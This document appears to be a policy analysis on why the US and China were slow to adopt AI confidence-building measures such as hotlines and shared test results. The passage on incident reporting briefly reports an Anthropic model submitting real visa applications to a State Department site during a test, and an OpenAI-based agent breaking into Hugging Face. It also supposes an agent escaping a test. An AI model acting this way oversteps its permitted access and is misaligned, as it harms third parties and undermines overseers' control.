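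The memo came much too late to explain why governments exchanged no test results in 2023 or 2024. It also did not prevent the agreement on the incident channel, which came about two weeks after the Chinese ministry's threat. Officials on both sides could evidently accept a channel for warnings while accusing each other of theft and suppression.

### Promises about what companies own

In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other immediately about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Both could keep this promise because their own officers guarded the weapons. Shoker and colleagues point out that many effective Cold War measures involved only governments. Frontier models belong to companies, whose engineers may be the only people who know about a strange test result. A president who promised to share such information with China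 would first have had to get it from the companies.

From 2023 governments acquired several ways to learn what companies knew:

| Arrangement | What companies disclose | To whom | Can it go to another state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023, voluntary | What new models can do and where they fail; information on managing risks | The public; governments and other companies | Published reports can; no procedure for the rest |
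| Biden's executive order, October 2023 to January 2025, binding | Safety test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | US Commerce Department | Not if the company asked for confidentiality, unless the president found that national defence required disclosure |
| Access for the British and American institutes, from November 2023 and August 2024, voluntary | The models themselves, often before release | The institute | Some joint work between allies; no procedure for rivals |
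| Seoul commitments, May 2024, voluntary | A plan for handling severe risks; further detail that is unsafe to publish | The public; "trusted actors" such as the home government for the detail | The published plan can; no procedure for the detail |
| EU AI Act, August 2025, binding | Serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office | Only to foreign regulators with a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53, January 2026, binding | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | The office may send reports to other state bodies and the federal government; foreign governments are not listed |

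The Seoul commitments came closest to covering both the United States and China, because the Beijing company Zhipu AI was among the 16 that signed them. Under the commitments, companies could decide which unpublished details to share. A company might inform its own government, but neither government had promised to tell the other anything.

A company could also break a voluntary commitment without a penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model card until about three weeks later, and explained the delay by calling the first release experimental. A foreign government that relied on the card would have had to wait, and neither it nor the US government could have forced Google to publish it sooner.

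Governments got their best information from the testing agreements, because officials could examine the models themselves. According to the news site MeriTalk, the first American agreements were signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's announcement does not mention passing results to foreign governments. If the US government had begun sending results to the Chinese government, a company could have stopped supplying its models, and CAISI would have lost the access its work depended on.

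Trump's executive order of June 2026 kept the arrangement voluntary. It provides for a framework under which developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and it rules out mandatory licences. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that in November two members of Congress introduced a bill that would compel developers to give the National Security Agency access before release. The bill would give the government the power to require access, but the results would go to a spy agency, which is even less likely than a standards institute to share them with the Chinese government.

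States made commitments about the chemical industry despite private ownership. Companies own most of the plants that inspectors visit in the United States under the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 1998, five years after the United States signed the Convention, Congress passed a law requiring American companies to file declarations and admit inspectors. Governments can therefore make commitments about what companies hold if their legislatures give them the power, though this takes time. Congress had not given the government that power over AI, and it is doubtful that company secrecy was the main reason.

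### Willing companies and a powerful state

The leading companies were not generally opposed to disclosure. They published system cards before any law required them to, and some of their employees helped write the 2023 catalog. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the American law firm Baker Botts, Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft law that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The draft would also override some state laws, which may partly explain its appeal to a company that operates in every state.

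This willingness had limits. Companies chose what to put in their system cards, and a firm that accuses Chinese developers of copying its models would probably object to sending them details of its tests. But the US government never publicly asked the companies to share results with China, so nobody knows whether they would have agreed.

China is a useful comparison because its government has much more power over companies. Since August 2023, developers of public chatbots that could influence opinion have had to undergo security assessments. Regulators can also make developers explain their training data and algorithms, and a 2017 law requires organisations to assist the intelligence services. If weak powers had been the only obstacle to exchanging test results, China could have offered its companies' results and challenged the United States to match them, but no exchange took place.

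This comparison is not decisive, since an exchange needs two governments and Beijing may have expected nothing in return. The Chinese assessments also dealt largely with whether a chatbot would produce politically forbidden content, so an American official would have learned little from them about hacking or biological weapons. Even so, the Chinese case suggests that stronger powers over American companies would not have been enough to bring about an exchange.

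### Why an incident channel needs domestic reports

Governments' limited power over developers is a greater problem for incident sharing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American broadcaster VOA that the two governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger would be unauthorised access to websites in either country by an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps.

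A recent case shows why he puts domestic reports first. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them. Anthropic reported the episode to the government and disclosed it in October.

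Suppose the website had belonged to the Chinese foreign ministry. Its staff would have seen an American company's software submitting false applications and might have asked Washington to explain. Unless Anthropic had already reported the episode, the American official who answered would have known nothing about it. He could honestly have denied that his government was involved, but he could not have explained what had happened, and his Chinese counterpart would have had little reason to believe him.

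In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published practices for handling incidents, but these were voluntary.

At the end of November, federal reporting requirements had been proposed in bills but not enacted. One bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. But the bill covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured testing,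 as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A company might therefore not have to report a breach like the one that led to the bill.

The deadlines also suit regulators better than governments managing a crisis. Fifteen days, which is also the normal limit in California, gives a company time to investigate, but a foreign government under attack from an unknown program would want an answer within hours. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 come closer to this by requiring network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The rules would cover a Chinese hospital whose network an AI agent had shut down, but it is less clear that they would cover a Chinese developer whose model had behaved strangely in a test.

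Triolo's requirement makes sense for a useful channel, but the lack of domestic reporting duties does not explain why governments had no hotline before 2026. Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September of that year, when the United States still had no federal duty to report. Even in 2024, Washington could have answered many Chinese questions without such a duty by telephoning the few American companies that build frontier models and asking what had happened, though it would have had to rely on their honesty.

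Domestic reports matter more when a government is supposed to give a warning before the other side has noticed anything. Such warnings raise the problem of secrecy again, and Triolo added that a channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. If an American AI agent escaped from a test and was moving towards Chinese networks, the most helpful warning would describe the software flaw it was exploiting, but the Chinese could then use the same flaw against American networks. Leaving out that detail would be safer, but the Chinese would not know which of their systems to repair.

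## The turn in United States policy in 2025

Soon after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, two of his predecessor's AI projects stopped: the official dialogue with China, which had produced one meeting and a joint statement on nuclear weapons, and the work among the states that had endorsed the American declaration on military AI. According to this explanation, governments had slowly begun to adopt confidence-building measures, but the new administration cared more about winning than about reassuring other countries, and it ended the process before it could produce anything larger.

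### What Biden's team handed over

Jake Sullivan is the main source for this view. He told the Los Angeles Times that the nuclear statement of November 2024 was "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. During the transition he advised Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but he found them "far more laissez-faire" than Biden's officials and not very interested.

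Sullivan's remarks at the time fit this account, so he did not invent his support for the dialogue in hindsight. Three days before he left office, he warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe, and said that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework. That month he also urged Trump's team not to make AI a partisan issue, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US*. His interviews are weaker evidence of what Trump's advisers thought, since he has an interest in portraying his successors as having dropped a promising project.

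In April 2025 Camp and Bachman noted that the new administration had not yet said whether it would continue the talks.

### From the January order to the Action Plan

Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI when he took office. On 23 January he signed a new one, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Officials had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with this policy.

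The revocation ended developers' duty to report safety test results to the Commerce Department, so the government again depended on what companies chose to share. An exchange of evaluations would have required such results. The new order did not mention talks with other governments, so it did not rule out a hotline or a second meeting with China. Biden had also asked officials in October 2024 for a strategy on international norms for AI, but Camp and Bachman could not tell whether anyone would finish it.

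In February France hosted an AI summit in Paris, the third in a series that Britain began in 2023 with a meeting on AI safety. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* quotes Vance telling the audience that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". He predicted that building, not "hand-wringing about safety", would win the AI future, the Washington Times (2025) reports. The United States then declined to sign the summit's final statement, which 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, the Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.

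The American refusal to sign the summit statement had almost no effect on the proposed measures, because the statement contained none of them. Its few concrete actions included a platform for public interest AI and a network of observatories to study the effect of AI on jobs. Britain also refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did too little to address the harder questions of national security. The French organisers had already shifted the summit's focus from safety to investment, and days after the summit Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Several governments were therefore losing interest in safety, although Vance expressed the change more bluntly than the others.

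In June, the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the American institute's name and renamed it CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept the job of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and testing their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Its other tasks included looking for backdoors in adversaries' models, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards. The government could therefore still produce the test results that an exchange would require, but the list of tasks does not mention sharing them with other governments, even allied ones.

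The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. Its introduction, which CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reproduces, compares the race for dominance in AI to the space race. Some of the plan's headings nevertheless resemble the workshop's measures. One calls for federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and another for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models.

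The measures in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) were meant to benefit the United States. Federal agencies and researchers would meet at least twice a year to share what they had learned about evaluations. CAISI would test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points and publish the results where appropriate, while the intelligence agencies collected information on foreign frontier projects. American officials could thus have learned more about Chinese AI, but without China's cooperation and without reassuring China in return.

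The plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on managing AI risks. This made the government less likely to promote provenance labels as a defence against fakes, though companies could still label AI-made content.

The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* notes that China published its own plan three days later. According to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, the plan called for global coordination on risk testing, incident response and transparency, with the United Nations at the centre. These subjects are close to three of the measures in the 2023 catalog. The offer may have been mainly for show, like China's earlier calls for talks on military AI. Washington could have tested it by proposing a bilateral version but showed no interest.

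### Speeches and a vote at the United Nations

Kratsios, the White House science director, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). The General Assembly opened a "global dialogue" on AI governance the next day, but this meeting did not deal with military AI, according to the same source. Kratsios also dismissed existential risk as an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. He repeated the rejection of global governance at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)).

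American opposition was firmer in these speeches than in at least one vote. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*, a summary on a news aggregator, mentions that in August 2025 UN members unanimously endorsed a resolution on preparing global AI governance. If that is right, the United States let the preparations go ahead and attacked their purpose a month later.

The American position made some of the proposed measures much less likely. The 2023 workshop had considered an international body to collect reports of AI incidents, and Puscas had suggested a UN expert group on confidence-building measures. Both would have needed broad support, and Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. However, UNIDIR's delegates had already rated the expert group poorly while Biden was president. Kratsios was objecting to centralised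 control, so his objection did not apply to a telephone line between two governments.

### The administration's reasons

The administration had a coherent case against global rules. Vance thought heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In lmmx's *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit* (2025), a copy of the speech that a user posted on the software site GitHub, he points to European laws on online content and data protection. Large companies can pay to comply with such laws, while some smaller ones block European users. He therefore suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Kratsios argued in New Delhi that bureaucracies and central control would hold back the adoption of AI.

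China was the other reason for the change in policy. Vance warned foreign governments that partnering with authoritarian regimes would let those regimes into their information infrastructure. The Action Plan accused international bodies of promoting burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and it called for countering Chinese influence in them. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* explains that the administration still wanted to take part in these bodies because it expected China to fill any gap the Americans left.

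This case is mostly about regulation, and most confidence-building measures are not regulations. A hotline, for example, would not have cost start-ups anything or protected large companies from competition. The objection to foreign bureaucracies does apply to an international incident body, which might come to demand reports from American companies. The worry about China applies to an exchange of test results, for reasons that Biden's officials would largely have accepted. Vance also denied that all safety concerns should "go out the window" and said that the United States did not want to act alone.

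So the stated reasons cannot explain the lack of interest in talks with Beijing. Kratsios's remark about existential risk comes closer, because an official who considers a danger imaginary has little reason to set up a hotline for it. Sullivan offers another explanation in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). He thinks Trump sees relations with China mainly in economic terms and wants deals with a leader he regards as an equal. This might explain why AI safety was not a priority in 2025, but it also suggests that Trump had no objection in principle to an agreement with Xi.

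### Abandoned, kept or never begun

The change in policy could end only projects that already existed. The table separates the projects into those the new administration stopped, those it kept, and those neither administration had started.

| Measure or project | January 2025 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue on AI | One meeting, one nuclear statement | No follow-up in 2025; officials explored a revival in 2026 | Abandoned, later revived |
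| Work under the Political Declaration | First plenary held, three working groups planned | Suspended | Abandoned |
| Duty to report test results to the Commerce Department | In force | Revoked | Abandoned |
| Government testing of new models | Voluntary agreements with two companies | Continued under CAISI, later with more companies | Kept |
| AI hotline with China | None | None before September 2026 | Not begun under Biden |
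| Incident reports shared with a rival | None | None before September 2026 | Not begun under Biden |
| Test results or red teaming shared with a rival | None | None in 2025 | Not begun under Biden |

None of the abandoned projects was a confidence-building measure already in use between rivals. The declaration did not include China, and the reporting duty was domestic. The dialogue with China was the most serious loss, because the two governments could have used it to negotiate any of the last three measures in the table.

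### The timing objection

The main difficulty for this explanation is that governments had ignored most of the proposals before Trump returned to office. Shoker and colleagues published the workshop's catalog in August 2023, so Biden had about 17 months to act on it. His officials favoured this kind of diplomacy and had good contacts with the people who proposed the measures. They had even longer to consider the CNAS catalog, which appeared the month Biden took office.

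The Biden administration's progress with China was slow. The White House's *Background Press Call on APNSA Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) shows that two months after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, a senior official still could not give reporters a date. Sullivan calls the nuclear statement the "lowest of low hanging fruit", yet he needed a year to persuade Beijing to agree to it. A hotline would have required more work, because officials had to decide who would answer, what counted as an emergency and how quickly to reply.

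Defenders of the explanation could answer that the possibility of a turn affected diplomacy before 2025. The Geneva talks took place less than six months before an American election, and Chinese leaders had little reason to make concessions to a president who might soon leave office. This may have delayed progress in 2024. But Biden and Xi agreed on the nuclear statement after Trump had won the election, so Beijing was willing to deal with an outgoing president, at least on a subject that suited it.

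The turn also explains little about why other governments did not adopt the measures. India and Pakistan could have added AI to their military contacts without asking Washington, and so could China and its neighbours. European governments could have proposed exchanging incident reports with Beijing. If the change in United States policy were the main obstacle, some of these governments would probably have adopted such measures among themselves.

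The turn can explain only a narrower set of outcomes. After January 2025 the United States did not follow up the talks of 2024, and it gave up leading the group of states behind the declaration. It also did not join the A Coruña text on military AI. Its absence probably gave other states less reason to accept demanding commitments there, although China had already rejected the previous text while Biden was in office.

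### If the dialogue had continued

Washington and Beijing went 17 months without agreeing on an AI hotline, but this does not prove that another year or two of talks would have failed. Suppose that under a government like Biden's the chance of an agreement was 5 per cent each month. The chance of 17 months without one would then be about 42 per cent (0.95¹⁷ ≈ 0.42), so the lack of a hotline by January 2025 would not be surprising. Over the next 20 months, until September 2026, the chance of an agreement would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64), and the turn in policy would probably have prevented one. If the monthly chance was only 2 per cent, the 20-month chance falls to about 33 per cent. The record up to January 2025 is compatible with both monthly figures, so any judgement about whether further talks would have succeeded has to rest on other evidence.

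Some of that evidence supports the higher figure. Xi had seemed convinced in 2023 that the two countries needed an emergency channel, and officials could build on the example of the nuclear statement. Sullivan thought informal expert talks could help prepare the next steps, though he added that the presidents themselves would have to take them. In 2026, once the White House wanted a channel, the two governments agreed on one within months. But by then both were alarmed about Mythos, so the speed of that agreement is weak evidence of what a calmer dialogue would have achieved in 2025.

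Other evidence supports the lower figure. Two leaders who apparently both wanted a channel had still not created one after 14 months. A government that continued Biden's policy would also have kept his chip controls, which the Chinese had complained about in Geneva. Trump relaxed some of them and, to Sullivan's surprise, let Nvidia sell the powerful H200 chip to China. If the chip dispute had been the only obstacle, that decision should have made talks easier.

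The trade war complicates any judgement about United States policy in 2025. Trump threatened China with tariffs of 145 per cent before backing down, and China threatened to withhold rare earths, which American industry needs. Talks on AI might not have survived this dispute even if the White House had wanted them, since China had suspended other dialogues over smaller disputes. But the tariffs were an American decision, and another president might have avoided the confrontation.

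The two governments also took an interest at different times. In 2024 the Americans wanted to discuss losing control of AI, but the Chinese found the subject abstract. In the summer of 2025 China proposed coordination on testing and incidents, and within two months Kratsios dismissed existential risk at the United Nations. A continued dialogue would have helped if China's proposal was sincere and Biden's successor had still been worried about the danger when China made it.

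## The lack of a crisis like those behind earlier measures

One explanation is that states neglect confidence-building measures until a shock makes them afraid, and that AI had produced no such shock before 2026. A serious scare might have made both governments worry about AI at the same time. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on AI governance, Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in the institutions of global order "requires crisis". His examples include the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. A hotline is much smaller than the United Nations, but scholars give a similar account of nuclear weapons. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi*, the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, and effective treaties came only after two decades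 of escalation and the Cuban missile crisis. Kühn and Williams give much the same account.

The claim can easily become circular. A triggering crisis is defined as a shock that makes leaders accept a measure they had neglected or refused, so every such crisis leads to a measure by definition. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same fault in talk of AI "warning shots", which people tend to define as whatever event convinces them of the danger. A fair test has to start with frightening events, including those that led to no measures, and look at what followed.

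### How a fright could lead to an agreement

A crisis can make leaders aware of a danger they share with a rival. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams to Moscow by handing them to a messenger. Its ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled that the embassy could only pray the man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). An expert could have described this weakness in a memo years earlier, but Kennedy and Khrushchev experienced it themselves as they waited for each other's replies.

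A shock can also make it politically easier to talk to a rival. Leaders who might ordinarily look weak for proposing talks may look reckless for refusing them after a public scare. They then want an agreement they can sign within months. Their officials have little time to devise one, so they use measures that experts have already drafted, which may include proposals that had been ignored for years.

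*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model of a race to artificial general intelligence to argue that even a warning shot would change little on its own. Suppose that coming first is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth nothing, and both countries expect to lose 50 from a possible disaster, whoever wins. If a warning shot raises that expected loss to 500, coming first is still worth 100 more than coming second, so each country has as much reason to race as before. A government that trusts its own system more than its rival's may even speed up, because it now has more to fear if the rival wins.

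This is a good argument against expecting a shock to stop a race, but a hotline gives neither country an advantage in the race. If a hotline cut the expected loss by a tenth, its value to each country would rise from 5 before the warning shot to 50 afterwards. A shock should therefore make leaders more willing to accept measures that don't set them back in the race, even if they keep racing.

### From shock to agreement

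The table lists seven shocks and the next agreement that dealt with the problem each one had exposed.

| Shock | Next agreement on the problem | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | US–Soviet hotline, 20 June 1963 | 235 |
| Warships collide in the Sea of Japan, 10 May 1967 | Incidents at Sea Agreement, 25 May 1972 | 1,842 |
| Reactor accident at Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | Convention on early notification, 26 September 1986, after a second accident | 2,739 |
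| Soviet false alarm of a missile attack, 26 September 1983 | Faster equipment for the hotline, 17 July 1984, already under negotiation | 295 |
| Chernobyl reactor accident, 26 April 1986 | Convention on early notification, 26 September 1986 | 153 |
| American and Chinese aircraft collide, 1 April 2001 | Memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, November 2014 | More than 4,900 |
| Americans shoot down a Chinese balloon, 4 February 2023 | Renewed military contacts, 15 November 2023 | 284 |

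The hotline is the best-known success, but the idea predates the Cuban missile crisis. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government in April 1962, as part of a draft treaty on general disarmament. In July the Soviet Union added a similar item to its own draft, but would not separate it from the rest of its programme. Both governments thought better communications were desirable, but they could not set them up without also agreeing on general disarmament.

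Six weeks after the Cuban missile crisis ended, the United States circulated a paper saying that states could take such steps one at a time. The American and Soviet governments signed the hotline agreement the following June, and the line began working at the end of August. The agreement required little of either side. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), each government looked after the equipment on its own territory and promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step". Both sides had also proposed advance notice of large military movements in 1961 and 1962, but European governments did not agree on even voluntary notice until Helsinki, almost 13 years after the crisis. The crisis seems to have led governments to adopt the least demanding of the proposed measures, but not the others.

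Governments moved faster still after Chernobyl. The Soviet authorities said nothing in public about the accident until after workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. On 21 May, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) called for a treaty. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and finished two treaty texts by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). States could sign both from 26 September.

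The experts could work this quickly because others had already done much of the thinking. In 1982 the IAEA had begun work on mutual help after nuclear accidents, and in January 1985 it published *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange*, which dealt with radioactive releases that cross borders. The guidelines were voluntary, but after Chernobyl governments were willing to make similar commitments binding.

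Under the convention, a state whose accident may send significant radiation abroad must immediately tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must also name a contact point that others can reach at any hour. The convention's list of facilities and activities covers reactors, fuel, waste and several uses of radioactive materials, but not nuclear weapons. States may choose to report other accidents. The nuclear powers did not accept a duty to report accidents with their weapons under this convention, even after a disaster that spread fallout across Europe.

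The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that Boris Shcherbina, the Soviet deputy premier, suggested that Moscow might not have disclosed the Chernobyl accident any sooner if the convention had already been in force. He said that officials had not at first understood what kind of accident it was. Yet he also told the newspaper that his commission knew on the first day that radiation had escaped, though not that it would cross the border. A duty to warn foreigners begins only when officials recognise that foreigners are in danger, and a frightened or embarrassed government can be slow to do so.

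The Incidents at Sea Agreement fits the explanation less well. Bogart (2018), discussing a history of these encounters in *Book Review*, notes that American and Soviet ships and aircraft had harassed one another since 1945. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970, according to FAS. According to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, two serious collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971, made the need for action obvious. The first may have helped persuade Moscow, but the Soviets had already agreed to talks before the second.

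The timing of summits mattered at least as much. Moss, a historian writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, points out that the first round of talks took place the same week the two governments announced President Nixon's visit to Moscow. The second round came days before he left. The visit gave the negotiators a deadline and both governments a reason to have an agreement ready to sign. The Soviets also set aside their demand, which the US Navy opposed, that ships and aircraft keep a fixed distance from one another. Naval officers then settled the text in two sessions of nine days each.

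Zhang Yuan, a Chinese historian of naval diplomacy, doubts that shared fear was the main motive. According to a summary of his talk in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he thinks each government mostly wanted fewer incidents on terms that suited its other aims, and that the agreement merely changed the form of the confrontation. The American navy secretary, John Lehman, said in 1985 that incidents were far less frequent than in the 1960s. Both men may be right, since two navies can have fewer incidents and still compete.

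### Crises that produced little

Crises led to the hotline and the Chernobyl convention, but they do not always produce such measures. In the autumn of 1983, the danger was arguably as great as in some better-known crises, but the diplomatic result was much smaller. On 26 September, Soviet satellites wrongly reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that the report was false. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* discusses this case alongside the Cuban crisis because an AI system in charge of either decision might have chosen to launch. In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officers feared that it was cover for an attack. Historians still disagree about how frightened the Soviet leaders were.

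The American and Soviet governments agreed in July 1984 to add faster equipment to the hotline, but President Reagan had proposed this in May 1983 and talks had opened that August, before Petrov's false alarm. In the weeks after Able Archer, Soviet delegates walked out of talks on missiles in Europe. The two governments did not agree on a more substantial measure until 1987, when they decided to set up a pair of centres for exchanging notices about missile launches and similar events. Most people outside the Soviet armed forces knew nothing about Petrov's alarm for years, so the two leaders could hardly have learned from it that they shared a danger.

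Even repeated crises do little to produce an agreement if the governments disagree about the cause and one of them dislikes the proposed remedy. The collision of American and Chinese aircraft in April 2001 was public and fatal, but it led to no new rules for such encounters for 13 years. Each government blamed the other. Dangerous encounters continued, including those involving the American ships *Impeccable* in 2009 and *Cowpens* in 2013, which Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* compares to the incidents that led to the 1972 agreement. Some American specialists also opposed copying that agreement. UNCLOS Debate's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* argues that international rules for preventing collisions already existed and that a Cold War instrument would cast the two countries as enemies.

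The balloon affair of February 2023 made contact between the United States and China politically harder before it made it easier. The American secretary of state postponed a visit to Beijing. According to Ruhl, the Biden administration gave more attention to crisis communications partly because China had neglected crisis channels during the affair. In November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to resume the military contacts that China had suspended in 2022, but this added no new measures.

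Three Mile Island is the most useful comparison with Chernobyl because the industry and the international agency were the same. The 1979 accident caused great alarm and led to large reforms of American regulation. Other countries sent observers and revised their own emergency plans. But very little radiation escaped, no foreign country suffered harm, and governments negotiated no treaty. The comparison is imperfect because the IAEA also had no guidelines ready in 1979 on notifying neighbouring countries.

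### Agreements without a crisis

The Helsinki measures of 1975 came from a bargain, and no particular scare made diplomats start or finish the talks. The Soviet Union had wanted a European security conference since 1954, mainly to secure recognition of the borders drawn after the Second World War. Western governments agreed once they could ask for concessions in return, including commitments on human rights and notice of military exercises. Diplomats began preparatory talks in November 1972 and finished negotiating more than two and a half years later.

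The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 and ended in September 1986, when the Soviet Union accepted inspections on its own territory. The Chernobyl accident five months earlier may have made Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, more willing to end some of his country's secrecy. But the conference had already been under way for more than two years when the accident happened, and governments had agreed on its task in September 1983, before the false alarm and Able Archer. A simpler explanation for the result is that Gorbachev was a new leader who wanted better relations with the West.

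The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents came from a working group attached to the talks on limiting strategic weapons, according to FAS. American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968. These accidents were frightening, but neither became a crisis between the superpowers, and the agreement came more than three years after the second.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, though no AI accident had prompted them to. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests extending the commitment to all nuclear-armed states, and argues that leaders' recognition of the risks has created an opportunity for such diplomacy. The commitment never went beyond a statement, so it shows only that leaders can agree on a statement about AI without a crisis.

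A defender of the strong claim could reply that the memory of the Cuban missile crisis influenced every later agreement between the superpowers, which is probably true to some extent. But if a crisis can still influence agreements 13 years later, then the 2001 crisis between the United States and China also counts, and the lack of a crisis can't explain why they neglected AI measures in 2023.

### Neither necessary nor sufficient

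Helsinki, Stockholm and the events of 1983, 2001 and 2023 show that a crisis is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new measure. Of the seven shocks in the table, only Cuba and Chernobyl led to one within a year. The other five are a reason not to generalize from these two famous cases. The table can't be used to estimate how often crises lead to new measures, because the seven are not a random sample and a complete list would include many forgotten scares.

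A crisis can still help, but the two quick successes shared other conditions besides fear. Leaders were directly exposed. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to wait for each other's messages, and European governments had to tell their citizens whether the milk was safe. Nobody could seriously dispute that slow telegrams had caused the first problem and a burning reactor the second. The remedies were also inexpensive, had already been set out in writing, and did not require either side to give up anything it needed to compete.

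The other shocks lacked at least one of these features. The false alarm of 1983 was secret. The governments involved in 2001 and 2023 disputed who was at fault, and China had reason to think that rules for close encounters would favour American patrols. At sea in the 1960s, captains faced the danger far more than presidents did, and the remedy became acceptable only after the Soviets stopped insisting on fixed distances, which may be why that agreement took five years. However, these features were drawn from a handful of past cases, so they naturally fit those cases. Testing them requires a case that played no part in choosing them, such as AI before April 2026.

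### AI events before April 2026

There were many AI accidents. Ruhl mentions thousands of entries in a public database of incidents in 2024. Most of the serious ones had victims and causes inside one country. In 2018, for example, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. In the Netherlands, tax officials used a risk-scoring algorithm in checks that wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Regulators, courts and parliaments could deal with both cases, and a hotline to a foreign government would not have helped. Like Three Mile Island, these cases gave governments reasons to change their own rules.

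In military cases, the facts were often in dispute. United Nations experts reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without an operator had hunted fighters in Libya in 2020, but nobody established publicly whether the drones had chosen their own targets. Few people dismissed the Chernobyl disaster as minor, but people may disagree about what an AI incident means even when they agree on the facts. *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry* observes that one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug that engineers can easily patch.

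The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had the most effect on governments, although it was a demonstration of ability rather than an accident. Within a year, Britain had held a summit on AI safety, and the United States and China had both signed the summit's declaration. Governments set up institutes to test models and wrote new rules for companies. The shock led governments to adopt existing proposals, but mainly domestic ones, because it gave no government a new reason to fear that a rival might misread its actions.

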